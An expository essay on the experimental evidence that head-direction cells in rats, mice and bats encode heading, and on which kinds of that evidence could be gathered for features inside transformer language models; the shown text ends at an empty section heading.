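# The evidence that head-direction cells encode heading, and which of it could be obtained for transformer features

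## What it means to say that a cell encodes heading

Head-direction cells are neurons that fire fastest when an animal's head points in one particular direction in the horizontal plane, wherever the animal is. This preferred direction differs from cell to cell, and the preferred directions of a large enough sample cover the whole circle. James Ranck found the first such cell in a rat in January 1984, after electrodes intended for one brain area ended up in the area next to it. Researchers have since found similar cells in bats, primates, birds, fish and insects. Neuroscientists commonly say that the cells encode heading, meaning the direction in which the head points (in flies, the body), and compare them to a compass.

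In rats, much of the work concerns three connected areas. The postsubiculum is a patch of cortex close to the hippocampus. The anterodorsal nucleus is a small part of the thalamus, the structure through which most sensory signals reach the cortex. The lateral mammillary nucleus lies deeper, at the base of the brain. Keshavarzi, Velez-Fort and Margrie (2023), in *Integration of vestibular and visual cues for navigation, visual processing and perception*, place the likely origin of the signal where the lateral mammillary nucleus connects with the dorsal tegmental nucleus, a brainstem area. Some cells in this circuit fire according to the speed and direction of head turns, and the circuit adds the turns up into a direction, which the thalamus relays to the cortex. Lesion results fit this order. According to *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, destroying the lateral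 mammillary nucleus abolishes the signal in both thalamus and cortex, and destroying the anterior thalamus abolishes it in the cortex. Muller, Ranck and Taube (1996), in *Head direction cells*, report that thalamic cells stay directional after the loss of the postsubiculum.

To record one of these neurons in a moving rat, an experimenter has to keep a wire very close to it as the animal walks. Taube, Muller and Ranck (1990), in *Head-Direction Cells Recorded from the Postsubiculum in Freely Moving Rats*, used a bundle of ten wires, each 0.025 mm thick and bare only at the tip. They fixed the bundle to the skull with the tips just above the postsubiculum, then lowered it in steps of 0.025 to 0.05 mm until a wire picked up the spikes (brief electrical pulses that a neuron produces when it fires) of a single cell. Neighbouring cells also produce spikes, so the electronics counted only those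 of one particular shape. During recording, the rat chased food pellets around a grey cylinder 76 cm across, with a white card on the wall as the only deliberate landmark. Sixty times a second, an overhead camera located two small lights on the rat's head, a red one above the nose and a green one 8 cm behind it. The line between them gave the head direction. A single light would have shown only the direction of travel, and the experimenters would have had to assume that the head pointed the same way.

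### Three claims in one verb

"This cell encodes heading" can mean three things. The weakest, the correlation claim, is that the cell's firing rate varies with heading. The content claim is that the firing represents heading rather than any of the many other things that vary with heading. The use claim is that the rest of the brain uses the firing as information about heading when the animal chooses which way to walk.

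Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2022) make a similar division in *Three aspects of representation in neuroscience*. They say that a neural representation correlates with what it represents, has a characteristic effect on behaviour, and serves a goal or purpose through that behaviour. The first two aspects correspond to the correlation claim and the use claim. Purpose helps to determine what a neural state represents, because it supplies a standard by which the state can be wrong.

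In an earlier paper, *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience* (2021), Baker, Lansdell and Kording point out that any neural process correlates with many things it does not represent. For example, many animals flee from a dark shape that expands in their field of view. The activity of some of their neurons correlates closely with the expanding shape, but the reason to flee is danger, and a pattern of light is not dangerous. Baker, Lansdell and Kording also ask that a representation be exclusive. If two groups of neurons run in parallel and either can drive the behaviour alone, neither has a good claim to be *the* representation. Head-direction cells are hard to judge by this criterion, because three connected areas contain cells with much the same tuning and some of those areas may simply pass the signal along.

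*Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) gives definitions that help specify how good the correlation is and exactly what it is with. Here s is the feature of interest (heading), r is the neural response and n is any other feature. H(s) is the uncertainty about s, in bits, and I(s;r) is the amount by which knowing r reduces it.

- Sensitivity is I(s;r)/H(s), the share of the uncertainty about heading that the firing removes.
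- Specificity is I(s;r)/H(r), the share of the variation in firing that heading accounts for.
- Invariance to n is 1 − I(n;r|s)/H(r|s). It is 1 when, with heading held fixed, the firing no longer depends on n at all.

Suppose an idealised noiseless cell is active over 90° of the circle and silent elsewhere. If the circle is divided into eight equally likely sectors, the uncertainty about heading is 3 bits. The cell is active a quarter of the time, so its activity varies by about 0.81 bits. Heading accounts for all of that variation, so specificity is 1. Sensitivity is only about 0.27, because the cell's activity removes about 0.81 of the 3 bits of uncertainty about heading. A single cell indicates only whether heading is within its 90° range, so a population of cells is needed to determine direction.

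Invariance matters most for the content claim, but its value depends on which other features the experimenter thought to vary. In an example from Pohl and colleagues, an experimenter looks for a neural response to the ripeness of apples, using a variety that is red when ripe and green when unripe. A response to colour alone will look like a response to ripeness until the experimenter tests ripe green apples. Similarly, an experimenter studying heading has to vary it independently of everything that normally accompanies it.

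None of these three quantities shows that the brain uses the activity. Activity can spread from an area involved in the task to one that isn't, where it will predict both the stimulus and the animal's choice without contributing to the choice. The best test is to change the activity directly while keeping the stimulus the same. Pohl and colleagues cite a study in which stimulating neurons that prefer one direction of visual motion biased monkeys' reports of what they saw toward that direction. This is stronger evidence than a lesion that impairs performance, which shows only that the tissue mattered somehow. The shift toward the neurons' preferred direction shows that the brain treated their firing as a signal of motion in that direction.

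### Why a content claim has to allow for error

Baker and colleagues argue that we can't say a neuron, or any other physical system, represents something unless we can also say when it misrepresents it. The same reasoning applies to a map, which can be wrong about the town it shows. If we defined what a map shows as whatever streets happen to match it, no map could be wrong, and calling it a map of a particular town would add nothing.

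Suppose a rat spends some time in the dark and all its head-direction cells shift by 40°, so that a cell that used to fire when the head pointed north now fires when it points 40° east of north. On a purely correlational account, this is not an error, because the cell has only changed which direction it correlates with. If the cell represents heading, its firing now misrepresents the rat's heading. Researchers can't tell from the recording alone which description is right, but they might be able to tell from the rat's behaviour. If the rat sets off for its nest 40° off course, the shift looks like an error that also misleads the rat.

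Head-direction cells have no fixed zero. Muller and colleagues describe them as signalling orientation relative to an arbitrary reference direction. The angle between any two cells' preferred directions stays constant, but the whole set can rotate relative to the room. Anyone who says the cells are wrong therefore has to specify a reference direction and justify it by something that matters to the animal, such as where the food is, rather than by the experimenter's coordinates.

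Philosophers offer two main sources for the standard. On backward-looking views, a component's function is what earlier versions of it did that explains why it is there now. Hearts circulate blood and also make a noise, but only the circulation explains why animals have hearts. On forward-looking views, a component's function depends on what it contributes to a goal that the animal pursues flexibly, across many starting points and obstacles. Baker and colleagues leave open which view is right, and the two will tend to coincide for a simple enough animal. Finding the way home would qualify as the purpose on either view. Experimenters can't measure a purpose with an electrode, so in practice they have to infer it from the pattern of an animal's successes and mistakes.

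The error we attribute to a cell can change by several degrees depending on which heading we take it to represent. Muller and colleagues cite measurements in which the spikes of anterodorsal thalamic cells lead the head's direction by about 37 milliseconds, compared with about 2 milliseconds in the postsubiculum. In a turn at 200° per second, the thalamic cells are therefore off by about 7° if they represent the present heading, but accurate if they represent the upcoming one. *The anterior thalamus provides a subcortical circuit supporting memory and spatial navigation* describes the cells as encoding the animal's "perceived directional heading", which allows for the animal's perception to be wrong.

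### The rival readings

An ordinary recording does not rule out several other explanations of the cells' activity, because the factors in the second column below normally vary with heading or act as proxies for it.

| Rival reading | What the firing would follow | Where it parts from heading |
|---|---|---|
| Sight of a landmark | A visible object at some angle from the nose | In the dark, or at different distances and positions around the object |
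| Location | The place where the animal is | When the animal faces different ways in one place |
| Neck or trunk angle | The bend of the neck or the lie of the body | When the body shifts under a still head |
| A fixed geophysical direction | Magnetic north, for example | When familiar landmarks rotate and the field does not |
| A bare sum of turns | The running total of the animal's own rotations | When the total has drifted and a landmark contradicts it |
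| Direction of travel | The animal's course over the ground | When the animal stands still or looks aside as it walks |
| A signal that nothing uses | Heading itself | Only in behaviour |

The landmark reading is easy to test in principle because, if it were right, a cell's preferred direction would depend on where the rat is. If a card is on the east wall of a round enclosure, a rat in the centre faces it by pointing east, a rat at the northern edge by pointing south-east, and a rat at the southern edge by pointing north-east. A cell that responded to the sight of the card straight ahead would therefore change its preferred direction by 90° between those two edges, whereas a head-direction cell should keep the same preferred direction everywhere.

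An angle from magnetic north is a heading of a sort, so the dispute over a magnetic signal is about the reference direction. On this reading, the cells do not tie direction to surroundings the animal has learned. *Head-direction cells as a neural compass in bats navigating outdoors* (Palgi, Ray and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence, from recordings of bats on a remote oceanic island. The cells kept their directions across the whole island regardless of the moon and stars, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Neuroscience in the Wild*. But Nachum Ulanovsky, a senior author of the study, says in the University of Oldenburg's *how fruit bats navigate in the wild* that the signal was rather unstable on the first nights and became very stable by the third. The earth's magnetic field was present throughout, so cells that simply followed it should have been stable from the first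 night. The field could still be one of several cues that the bats learned to combine.

A sum of turns is harder to distinguish from heading, because adding up turns gives the correct heading as long as the sum is accurate. The sum soon becomes inaccurate because small errors accumulate, and Muller and colleagues observe that a system running on self-motion alone must drift. The test is therefore whether something outside the animal can correct the sum.

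In the last row of the table, the variable is heading, as the content claim says, but the use claim is false. This is a real possibility. Muller and colleagues proposed that the cells let a rat line up a remembered route with its surroundings, but admitted that the scheme "lacks empirical backing". They could cite experiments in which lesions of the postsubiculum or the anterodorsal nucleus impaired rats in mazes. But *Why Isn't the Head Direction System Necessary for Direction?* (Dillingham and Vann, 2019) reviews repeated findings that animals without a lateral mammillary nucleus, a main source of the signal, still manage tasks that should depend on telling directions apart. Neither kind of result is decisive. A rat without the signal may solve the maze in a way that an intact rat would not, and a lesion may impair a rat by removing something other than its sense of heading.

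### Rings in brains and in transformers

The usual explanation of how the cells maintain a direction is a ring attractor. This model places the cells in a circle, ordered by preferred direction. The circle represents their connections rather than their positions in the brain; in the rat's postsubiculum, neighbouring cells do not tend to share a preferred direction. Cells close together on the circle excite each other, and cells far apart inhibit each other. The network then settles into a state where one patch of cells, the bump, is active and the others are silent. The bump's position on the ring is the heading that the population signals. Since the connections are the same all the way round, the bump can rest anywhere and stays there without input. When the head turns, a second set of cells, driven by the vestibular organs of the inner ear, moves the bump in the matching direction, and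 cells that respond to familiar sights can realign it with the room. This mechanism alone does not determine what the bump represents, because the same kind of ring could store the time of day just as well.

Similar shapes turn up in transformers, the neural networks behind current language models. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes an activation vector, a list of numbers that is often thousands of entries long. Each layer modifies this vector, and the network uses the final version to predict the next token. A feature is a pattern in the activation vectors that varies with some property of the text. In the simplest case it is a single direction, and the further a vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the property is present. Other features span several directions, and researchers have found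 some in which the vectors for the days of the week lie on a loop in calendar order. *The physics of representation* defends saying that such a model encodes the day, much as a rat's brain encodes heading. It argues that the internal states of artificial networks play the same representational role as those of brains. Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, note that researchers already apply the concept to people, animals and deep neural networks. A loop in calendar order establishes only a correlation, however. To support the claim that the model represents the day, researchers also have to show that the loop follows the day rather than, say, the spelling or position of the word, that it can be wrong about the day, and that later layers use it when the model works out which day comes next.

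## The first recordings: firing rate against head direction

Ranck first described the cells qualitatively, in a 1984 conference abstract. According to Dudchenko, Wood and Smith (2019), in *A new perspective on the head direction cell system and spatial behavior*, the first cell fired over a range of about 90°, and its firing did not seem to depend on where the rat was or what it was doing. A full paper appeared six years later. Taube (2025), in *The Discovery of Head Direction Cells*, recalls that Muller persuaded Ranck to wait until their laboratory in Brooklyn had a video system that could track two lights on a rat's head. The system was unfinished when Taube arrived in 1986. By then Ranck had turned to theoretical questions about space, so Taube made most of the recordings, during 1987.

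With the video system, the laboratory could draw tuning curves, which plot a cell's firing rate against head direction. In *Head-Direction Cells Recorded from the Postsubiculum in Freely Moving Rats. I* (Taube, Muller and Ranck, 1990), each session in the cylinder lasted eight minutes, and a curtain hid the rest of the laboratory. The experimenters threw in three or four food pellets a minute so that the rat kept moving and covered the whole floor. The system collected 28,800 samples per session, each with a head direction and a spike count. A computer sorted the samples by head direction into 60 bins of 6° and divided the spikes in each bin by the time the head had spent there. Without that division, a cell could seem to prefer north merely because the rat had faced north for longest.

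Taube's team recorded 239 postsubicular cells in 16 rats, and 61 of them (about 26%) were head-direction cells. Muller and colleagues cite another survey of the postsubiculum that found 26 in 71, or 37%. Taube's team used the video system on only the last 25 well-isolated cells, and excluded one because its firing properties changed during two sessions. The measurements below come from the other 24 cells, in seven rats. Their observed peak rates ranged from about 6 to 115 spikes per second, with a mean of 36. Away from the preferred direction, 17 of the 24 fired less than once a second. Every cell's peak rate was at least ten times its background rate.

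### A triangle for each cell

The firing rate fell in nearly a straight line on either side of the preferred direction, so Taube and colleagues summarised each tuning curve as a triangle, with one line for the rising side and another for the falling side. The lines meet at the preferred direction and peak rate, and they reach zero at the ends of the firing range.

In their worked example, the peak is 80.2 spikes per second at 118.5°, and the range runs from 63.5° to 164.6°. For a head direction θ, the model gives:

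- rate = 80.2 × (θ − 63.5) / 55.0, for θ between 63.5° and 118.5°
- rate = 80.2 × (164.6 − θ) / 46.1, for θ between 118.5° and 164.6°

When the head points to 90°, the predicted rate is 80.2 × 26.5 / 55.0, or about 38.6 spikes per second. But the model predicts the same rate at about 142°, on the other side of the peak, so the cell's rate can't distinguish these two headings, which are 52° apart. A second cell with a preferred direction of 60° and a range of average width would distinguish them, because it would fire at 90° and be silent at 142°.

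The measured curves are a little rounder than triangles, with blunt tops and short tails. Taube and colleagues attributed this largely to their method. Averaging over 6° bins flattens a sharp peak, and the green light on the rat's head wobbled as the rat walked. The fitted peaks averaged about 4 spikes per second higher than the observed ones, and binning accounts for about half of that difference. Other researchers fit a smooth bell-shaped curve instead. Either shape leaves the same ambiguity about head direction, because any curve with a single peak passes through each lower rate twice.

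The cells' firing ranges averaged 83.4° and varied from 57° to 118°. Their preferred directions were spread evenly around the circle. If each preferred direction is drawn as an arrow of length 1, the average of the arrows has length 1 when all the cells prefer the same direction and 0 when the arrows cancel out. For the 24 cells, the length was 0.045. With ranges this wide, five or six of the 24 cells would be active at any heading, each at a different point on its own triangular tuning curve, and together they would determine the direction.

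The tuning was also stable over time. Taube and colleagues ran repeat sessions on 20 cells and excluded one that did not keep its preferred direction. In the other 19, the preferred direction differed between sessions by 2.5° on average and by 18° at most. They recorded one cell 11 times over 23 days, and its tuning hardly changed. According to Neuroscience News' *The Brain's Compass Keeps Memories Stable*, more recent work at McGill University found that the head-direction system sets a reference direction when an animal first enters a place and restores it weeks or months later.

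### Location and the sight of the card

A rat in a small enclosure may tend to be in one part of the floor when it faces east. To test whether location explained the firing, Taube and colleagues divided the floor into 12 sections of equal area and drew a separate tuning curve for each. This left about 40 seconds of data per section, so they widened the direction bins to 18°. In all 24 cells, the preferred direction in each section was close to the cell's overall preferred direction. A cell that signalled location would have fired in some sections whichever way the rat faced, and stayed silent in the rest.

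These section-by-section curves also count against the landmark reading, which predicts that a cell's preferred direction changes with the rat's position. The middle of the card is 38 cm from the centre of the cylinder. With the card due east, a card detector's preferred direction would shift by 2 × arctan(30/38), or about 77°, between points 30 cm north and 30 cm south of the centre. That is nearly the whole width of an average firing range, so the cell's two tuning curves would barely overlap. The preferred direction of a cell that responded to one edge of the card, which covered 100° of the wall, would shift by about 70°. Taube and colleagues found instead that each cell's preferred directions were parallel all over the floor.

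The prediction is the same for a cell that fires when the card is to one side, say 60° to the left of the nose. A population of such cells, each tuned to a different angle, would have preferred directions spread evenly around the circle, as the real cells do. The even spread is therefore not evidence against card detectors. The argument against them depends on the directions being parallel.

The argument also applies only to nearby objects. An object 3 m from the centre would shift a detector's preferred direction by about 11° between the same two points, less than the width of one 18° bin. The earth's magnetic field would not shift it at all. The curtain hid most distant objects, and Muller and colleagues reject the magnetic explanation because the preferred directions turn with the card.

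Location could still affect how fast a cell fires without changing its preferred direction. This is hard to measure near a wall, because a rat can't face north with its head against the south wall unless its body is inside the wall. A cell that prefers north will therefore fire little near the south wall, and a map of its average firing will make it look sensitive to location. Taube and colleagues dealt with this by drawing eight maps per cell, one for each 45° range of head direction. They had enough data to do this for 13 cells, and judged that only one fired detectably faster in one part of the cylinder.

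Peyrache, Schieferstein and Buzsáki (2017), in *Transformation of the head-direction signal into a spatial code*, measured the effect of walls more systematically, in mice. For each cell, they generated artificial spikes that depended only on the cell's tuning curve and the mouse's heading at each moment. The artificial spikes still seemed to carry information about location. This information was spurious, so the researchers subtracted it from the information in the real spikes. Very little was left in the anterodorsal thalamus, but some cells in the postsubiculum still carried real information about the walls. One cell that preferred south fired mostly along the east wall and hardly at all along the west wall, although the mouse could face south beside either. Its firing was best predicted by heading combined with the presence of a wall on the animal's left.

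About 40% of the postsubicular head-direction cells were sensitive to walls in this way, compared with about 10% of the thalamic ones. The 1990 recordings came from the postsubiculum, so they probably understated the influence of location, which is hard to see in maps judged by eye. The wall-sensitive cells still have a preferred direction, so their sensitivity does not show that they encode location instead of heading. But the claim "heading and nothing else" fits the thalamus better than the postsubiculum, where Ranck found the cells.

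### Neck, tilt and behaviour

A rat can face east with its body in line with its head or with its neck bent, so a cell might signal the angle of the neck or the position of the trunk. Muller and colleagues report two results that help separate these possibilities from heading. When the head points in a fixed direction, a cell's rate stays nearly constant however the body lies, which would be surprising if the cell signalled neck angle. When an experimenter turns the head while the body stays still, the rate changes strongly, which would be surprising if the cell signalled the position of the trunk. Both results come from watching the rat while listening to the amplified spikes. Nobody measured the angle of the trunk, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

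The experimenters also tested tilt by hand, holding the rat and pointing its nose up or down (pitch) or tipping its head to one side (roll), by up to 90°. Neither changed the firing as long as the head kept the same direction in the horizontal plane. The video system could provide little evidence about tilt, because tilting the head brings the two lights closer together in the view from above, and the analysis discarded samples in which the tilt exceeded about 52°.

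Tilt does matter in bats, where Arseny Finkelstein and colleagues found cells that form a three-dimensional compass. They recorded from Egyptian fruit bats while tracking the angles of their heads (The Scientist, *Bat Navigation Revealed*). Horizontal direction and pitch are both cyclic, so a code for the two together is shaped like a doughnut rather than a ring. Popular Science's *A Special Brain Compass Helps Bats, And Other Animals, Navigate Correctly* quotes the researchers' prediction that such cells may also exist in mammals that don't fly but move through complex spaces or often tilt their heads, such as squirrels, cats and primates.

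Direction in the horizontal plane is enough to describe the heading of a rat on a level floor, but it may not be enough for an animal that climbs or flies. Suppose an animal walks straight over the north pole of a large ball. It faces north until it reaches the pole and south immediately afterwards, although it has not turned. *Neural encoding of large-scale three-dimensional space* points out that a cell signalling north on the ball's surface would have to reverse abruptly at the pole. For climbing or flying animals, "heading" may be too narrow a name for what the cells represent.

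The last control in the 1990 study was for behaviour. A cell that fired when the rat ate or reared would appear to be tuned to direction if the rat usually faced the same way while doing so. Taube and colleagues found that a cell's preferred direction was the same whether the rat was eating, grooming, rearing, walking, running or motionless. However, cells had a weak tendency to fire faster at the preferred direction when the rat moved quickly.

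Thalamic cells in mice are much more sensitive to what the animal is doing. Hijazi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity and sensorimotor specialization of head direction cells in the mouse thalamus*, held each mouse's head still while it was free to run or rest on a disc. Of 16 cells, 11 fired at high rates whenever the mouse ran, and the other 5 abruptly stopped firing. Pulses of bright light changed the firing of 34 of 46 cells. A click made 14 of 26 cells fire faster when the mouse faced the cell's preferred direction, but not at other headings. The click therefore seems to amplify a directional signal rather than act as a separate stimulus that the cell encodes.

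These effects make a single cell even less informative about heading. A cell that stops firing whenever the mouse runs will be silent even when the running mouse faces the cell's preferred direction, so its silence gives no information about which way the mouse is facing. The effects also lower the cells' specificity, meaning the share of variation in firing that heading explains. They do not provide an alternative explanation for the directional tuning itself, because running, light and sound are not directions.

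### Turning an animal that does not turn itself

A rat that turns its own head also sends commands to its muscles and feels them move. If the cells fired only during such movements, they might be signalling something about the rat's actions rather than its heading. Taube, Muller and Ranck (1990) tested this in the companion paper, *Head-direction cells recorded from the postsubiculum in freely moving rats. II*, by holding rats by hand and moving them around the cylinder. The preferred directions and firing ranges stayed the same, but the maximal rate fell in 7 of 9 cells. The effect can be stronger in the thalamus. Hijazi and colleagues note that restraining a rat by hand can silence some thalamic head-direction cells while leaving others unaffected.

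The drop in rate shows again why the brain can't read heading from one cell. Suppose handling halved the example cell's peak, from 80.2 to about 40 spikes per second. A rate of 38.6 would then mean that the head was pointing almost exactly in the preferred direction, instead of more than 20° away from it. The relative activity of many cells would be more reliable, provided handling affected them all in a similar way. If it silenced some of them completely, the brain would have to use the remaining cells.

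A hand-held rat, however, is in someone's grip as well as no longer moving itself. Shinder and Taube (2011), in *Active and passive movement are encoded equally by head direction cells*, returned to the anterodorsal thalamus and rotated rats whose heads were painlessly fixed to a frame. *Rat thalamic neurons encode complex combinations of heading and movement directions* reports that the cells fired much as they do in freely moving rats. The earlier loss of firing therefore probably came from the handling, not from the absence of voluntary movement. Restraint alone can't fully explain the loss either, because a head-fixed rat is also restrained.

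Passive rotation has since become a routine way to find the cells. *Protocol for identifying head direction cells in mice* describes how an experimenter rotates an awake mouse and watches for a cell that fires when the head points in one direction. Hijazi and colleagues found 120 head-direction cells this way. They turned the apparatus by hand at an average of 0.67° per second, so a full circle would have taken about nine minutes. At that speed, the cells can hardly have been signalling the mouse's own turning movements.

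Experimenters can also keep the head still and turn the surroundings. In *Coregistration of heading to visual cues in retrosplenial cortex*, mice with their heads fixed stood in a walled round chamber that floated on air and could turn around them. Cells in the retrosplenial cortex, an area connected to the postsubiculum, were tuned to the direction of the head relative to the chamber. At least for these cells, firing depends on the head's direction relative to its surroundings, which can change when either of them turns.

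### The same test on an island

All the rodent experiments took place indoors, in spaces that an animal could survey from almost any point. Palgi and colleagues recorded from six wild-caught fruit bats on an island about 350 m by 250 m, where cliffs, boulders and tents always hid part of the view. Each bat flew at night carrying a GPS receiver and a miniature recorder. According to The Transmitter's *Diving in with Nachum Ulanovsky*, these were the first recordings of single cells from mammals behaving outdoors.

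Of the 406 bat neurons, 97 (24%) were head-direction cells, close to the share in the first rat study. Their tuning was much broader than in the rats, with an average width of 117° at half the peak rate, compared with about 42° for a triangular tuning curve with an 83° base. In sessions with at least ten neurons, a statistical decoder could still estimate the bat's direction from their combined firing with a median error of 30°.

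The larger space makes the parallel-directions argument much stronger. An object a few metres away could have kept the preferred directions nearly parallel across the cylinder, but on the island a landmark would have to be kilometres away to do the same. Palgi and colleagues considered whether the cells have the same preferred direction everywhere or form a mosaic, with a different preferred direction in each area depending on the landmarks there. The western and southern shores run at about 90° to each other, so if preferred directions depended on the nearest shoreline, they should have differed by about 90° between the two shores. In the 50 cells with enough data, the median difference was less than 30°.

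Palgi and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a finer analysis. They drew a separate tuning curve for each 40 m square of the island and compared it with the curve for the rest of the island. The median correlation was about 0.75. They also searched for the cells that the mosaic hypothesis predicts, with sharp tuning in one area but weak tuning overall, and found no convincing examples.

At night, the Moon and the stars are the obvious visible objects far enough away to lie in nearly the same direction from anywhere on an island. Palgi and colleagues compared the tuning of 20 cells with and without the Moon in view. When it was out of view, it was below the horizon for half of the cells, and clouds covered both the Moon and the stars for the other half. The tuning curves remained similar, with a median correlation of 0.84. The bats probably relied on the island's landmarks, and somehow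 kept a consistent direction between places where they saw different landmarks.

The outdoor recordings are weaker than the laboratory ones in two respects. The bats flew nearly level, so the researchers could not test whether the cells were also tuned to pitch. The tuning curves plot firing against flight direction because the instruments measured it more reliably than head direction. The two were closely correlated (0.88), so flight direction is a reasonable substitute for head direction. But using it makes it hard to tell whether the cells encode heading or direction of travel, although they did keep their preferred directions when the bats were sitting still.

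## Moving the landmark and setting it against self-motion

The bats' cells held one direction across a whole island, but a recording in unchanged surroundings can't show what sets that direction. In the second of their 1990 papers, Taube and colleagues recorded a cell in the grey cylinder, then recorded it again after turning the white card around the wall, removing the card, or moving the rat to an enclosure of a different shape. They usually took the rat out before moving the card.

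When the card turned, the preferred directions turned with it by nearly the same angle. The tuning curves shifted, but their peak rates, firing ranges and asymmetry hardly changed.

Removing the card also left the peak rate and the firing range unchanged, whereas a cell that responded to the sight of the card should have stopped firing. In 8 of 13 cells, however, the preferred direction moved by at least 24°, compared with at most 18° between repeat sessions with nothing changed. The other five cells stayed within 24° of their old direction. If the preferred directions without the card were random, each would have a 48 in 360 chance of landing that close, so fewer than two of the 13 cells would be expected to do so. Some other cue therefore probably held the direction in several cells. It could have been a smell on the floor, or the rat's own record of its turns while the experimenter carried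 it out and back.

The square and rectangular enclosures had walls of the same height and colour as the cylinder, about the same floor area, and a white card along about a quarter of the perimeter. The preferred direction moved by at least 48° in 8 of 10 cells in the rectangle and 3 of 8 in the square. Muller and colleagues note that when the enclosure changes shape, hippocampal place cells, which fire when the rat is in a particular spot, may stop firing or start firing in an unrelated spot, whereas head-direction cells never go silent.

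The shape of the enclosure does not always matter. *Nucleus reuniens of the thalamus contains head direction cells* reports that switching between a circle and a square had no effect on ten cells in another part of the thalamus. Disorientation may explain the difference. In a doctoral thesis, *Integration of sensory cues by the head direction system*, Knight found that shape influenced the cells more in disoriented rats than in rats that still had their bearings.

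Taube's team twice recorded a pair of head-direction cells at the same time. After every change to the surroundings, the preferred directions of both cells in a pair rotated by the same angle. Two pairs is a small sample, but some years later Skaggs, Knierim and colleagues reported in *A Model of the Neural Basis of the Rat's Sense of Direction* that every pair recorded up to then had behaved this way. Recordings from much larger groups of cells have since shown the same pattern.

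### What the elimination argument leaves

Muller and colleagues used these results to argue against other explanations. The parallel preferred directions had already counted against a simple response to the card, but the cells could still have been responding to the earth's magnetic field or other very distant stimuli. The preferred directions turned when the card was moved, even though those stimuli stayed in place.

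The argument is good evidence that the cells don't follow only a magnetic field or only a view of the card, but it is weaker evidence against a minor contribution from either. *Weighted cue integration in the rodent head direction system* (Knight, Piette and colleagues, 2014) reviews the rotation experiments and reports that the cells nearly always turn slightly less than the landmark. In one of the studies it lists, experimenters mildly disoriented each rat outside the enclosure and turned the card by 90°, and 19 cells fell about 15° short. *Entorhinal-retrosplenial circuits for allocentric-egocentric transformation of boundary coding* reports a larger shortfall, with a median shift of 62.9° across 28 cells when a set of landmark lights and the rest of the apparatus were turned by 90°. A shortfall would be expected if something that stayed still in the room also influenced the cells. The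 candidates are sounds, a sense of direction that the rat had not fully lost and, as far as these data go, the magnetic field. Skaggs and colleagues state in a footnote that the magnetic field has been ruled out as an explanation of the firing, and the drifting cells described below support this, since a magnetic compass should not drift.

Several explanations remain. A cell might combine the angle of the card with the rat's location. If the card is due east, a rat facing east sees the middle of the card 38° to its right from 30 cm north of the centre, and 38° to its left from 30 cm south. A cell that fired for the first view at the northern point and the second at the southern point would have the same preferred direction at both. This is more a way of computing heading than an alternative to it, though a cell that relied on it entirely would lose its tuning when the card disappeared.

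A more serious alternative is that the cells encode a running total of the rat's turns instead of its heading. The rat was usually outside the cylinder while the card moved, so seeing the card on re-entry could have set the total's starting value, and the rat's own movements could have updated it from there. Cells that encoded such a total would also have parallel preferred directions that rotate with the card and persist after it is removed. To exclude this explanation, an experimenter has to change the landmark while the rat is inside and keeping track of its turns.

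### Heading from which zero?

Let h be the direction of the head in the room, z the reference direction, and p the angle from that reference at which a particular cell fires fastest. The cell peaks when h − z = p, so its preferred direction in the room is p + z. Turning the card changes only z. Pairs of cells turn together because the angle between their preferred directions, p₁ − p₂, does not depend on z.

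If the cells represent absolute heading, h, then turning the card by 90° makes them all wrong by about 90°. If they represent h − z, where z is whatever reference the cells currently have, they are still right after the card turns, but they could never be wrong, because any drift or badly measured turn would count as a change in z.

A more useful candidate between these is heading relative to the surroundings that the animal has learned. Here z is the direction that the cells had when the animal learned the place, and it turns with whatever stable features the animal learned. A drift away from those features is an error, even though the original choice of zero was arbitrary. It is harder to decide what counts as an error when the experimenter turns one feature and leaves the rest alone. In the cylinder, pellets landed at random all over the floor, so nothing the rat needed lay in any particular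 direction. The experiment therefore gives no reason to treat the card rather than the room as the surroundings, or the reverse.

Researchers switch between these contents without saying so. Taube and colleagues describe the effect of their manipulations as a change in the reference direction, but also say that the cells represent the animal's spatial relationship with its environment. Muller and colleagues, who call the reference direction arbitrary, elsewhere write of the direction of the head in the environment. They call the information that landmarks provide "absolute", as opposed to the relative information in the animal's own movements. Skaggs and colleagues call a correctly working system "an absolute compass". Page, Walters and colleagues (2014), in *A theoretical account of cue averaging in the rodent head direction system*, say that landmarks realign the system with the animal's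 "true" head direction, which makes sense only if there is a standard outside the cells. The difference is harmless for many purposes, but it matters when a landmark moves, because the same recording is then a large error on one description and a correct answer on another.

### Changing the card with the rat inside

Goodridge and Taube (1995) tested the landmark against the rat's running total of its own turns, which the experiments described so far had not done. According to Muller and colleagues, the experimenters ran one session with the card in place, then took the rat out, removed the card, and ran another session without it. If the cell's preferred direction had moved by more than 30°, they put the card back in its original position while the rat was in the cylinder. In most cases the preferred direction immediately returned to its original value, to within 7° according to Knight and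 colleagues.

When the card reappeared in its original place, the cells' preferred directions jumped back almost exactly to their old alignment. The rat had not turned through that angle, so the cells can't be signaling only a running sum of its turns. When the experimenters put the card back 90° from its original place, the preferred directions shifted toward it but stopped about 40° short. The difference between these two results fits the idea of a learned direction.

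In Taube and Burton (1995), a door in the familiar cylinder opened onto a runway that led to a box the rat had never seen. On the first trip, the preferred direction stayed the same all the way to the box. The rat had no learned landmarks there, so it must have kept track of direction from its own movements, perhaps helped by stationary sounds or smells. The experimenters then turned the card in the cylinder by 90° and put the rat back. The preferred direction followed the card but fell about 20° short across 24 cells. When the rat next walked into the runway and the box, the preferred direction suddenly returned to its original direction relative to the room.

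During that walk, one cell had two preferred directions roughly 70° apart. If the cell encodes absolute heading, it was badly wrong in the cylinder and right in the box, but if it encodes heading relative to learned surroundings, it was approximately right in both, because each place had acquired its own reference direction on the earlier visit. The sudden change at the doorway again rules out a running total of the rat's turns, since the rat made no 70° turn there. It also limits the parallel-directions result to surroundings that share a reference direction, and an experimenter can give two connected places different ones.

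Landmarks that look alike show how visual cues and self-motion each contribute to the cells' firing. *Retrosplenial and postsubicular head direction cells compared during visual landmark discrimination* describes rats in an arena with two opposed cues, which were visually identical in some sessions. Within such a session, each cell kept a single preferred direction, whereas a cell driven only by the visual scene would have fired at both of the headings that matched the view, 180° apart. The authors' preferred explanation is that the system settled on one of the two alignments when the rat entered, and that the rat's own movements then kept it there because nothing in them corresponded to a sudden reversal.

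### How a landmark gains and loses control

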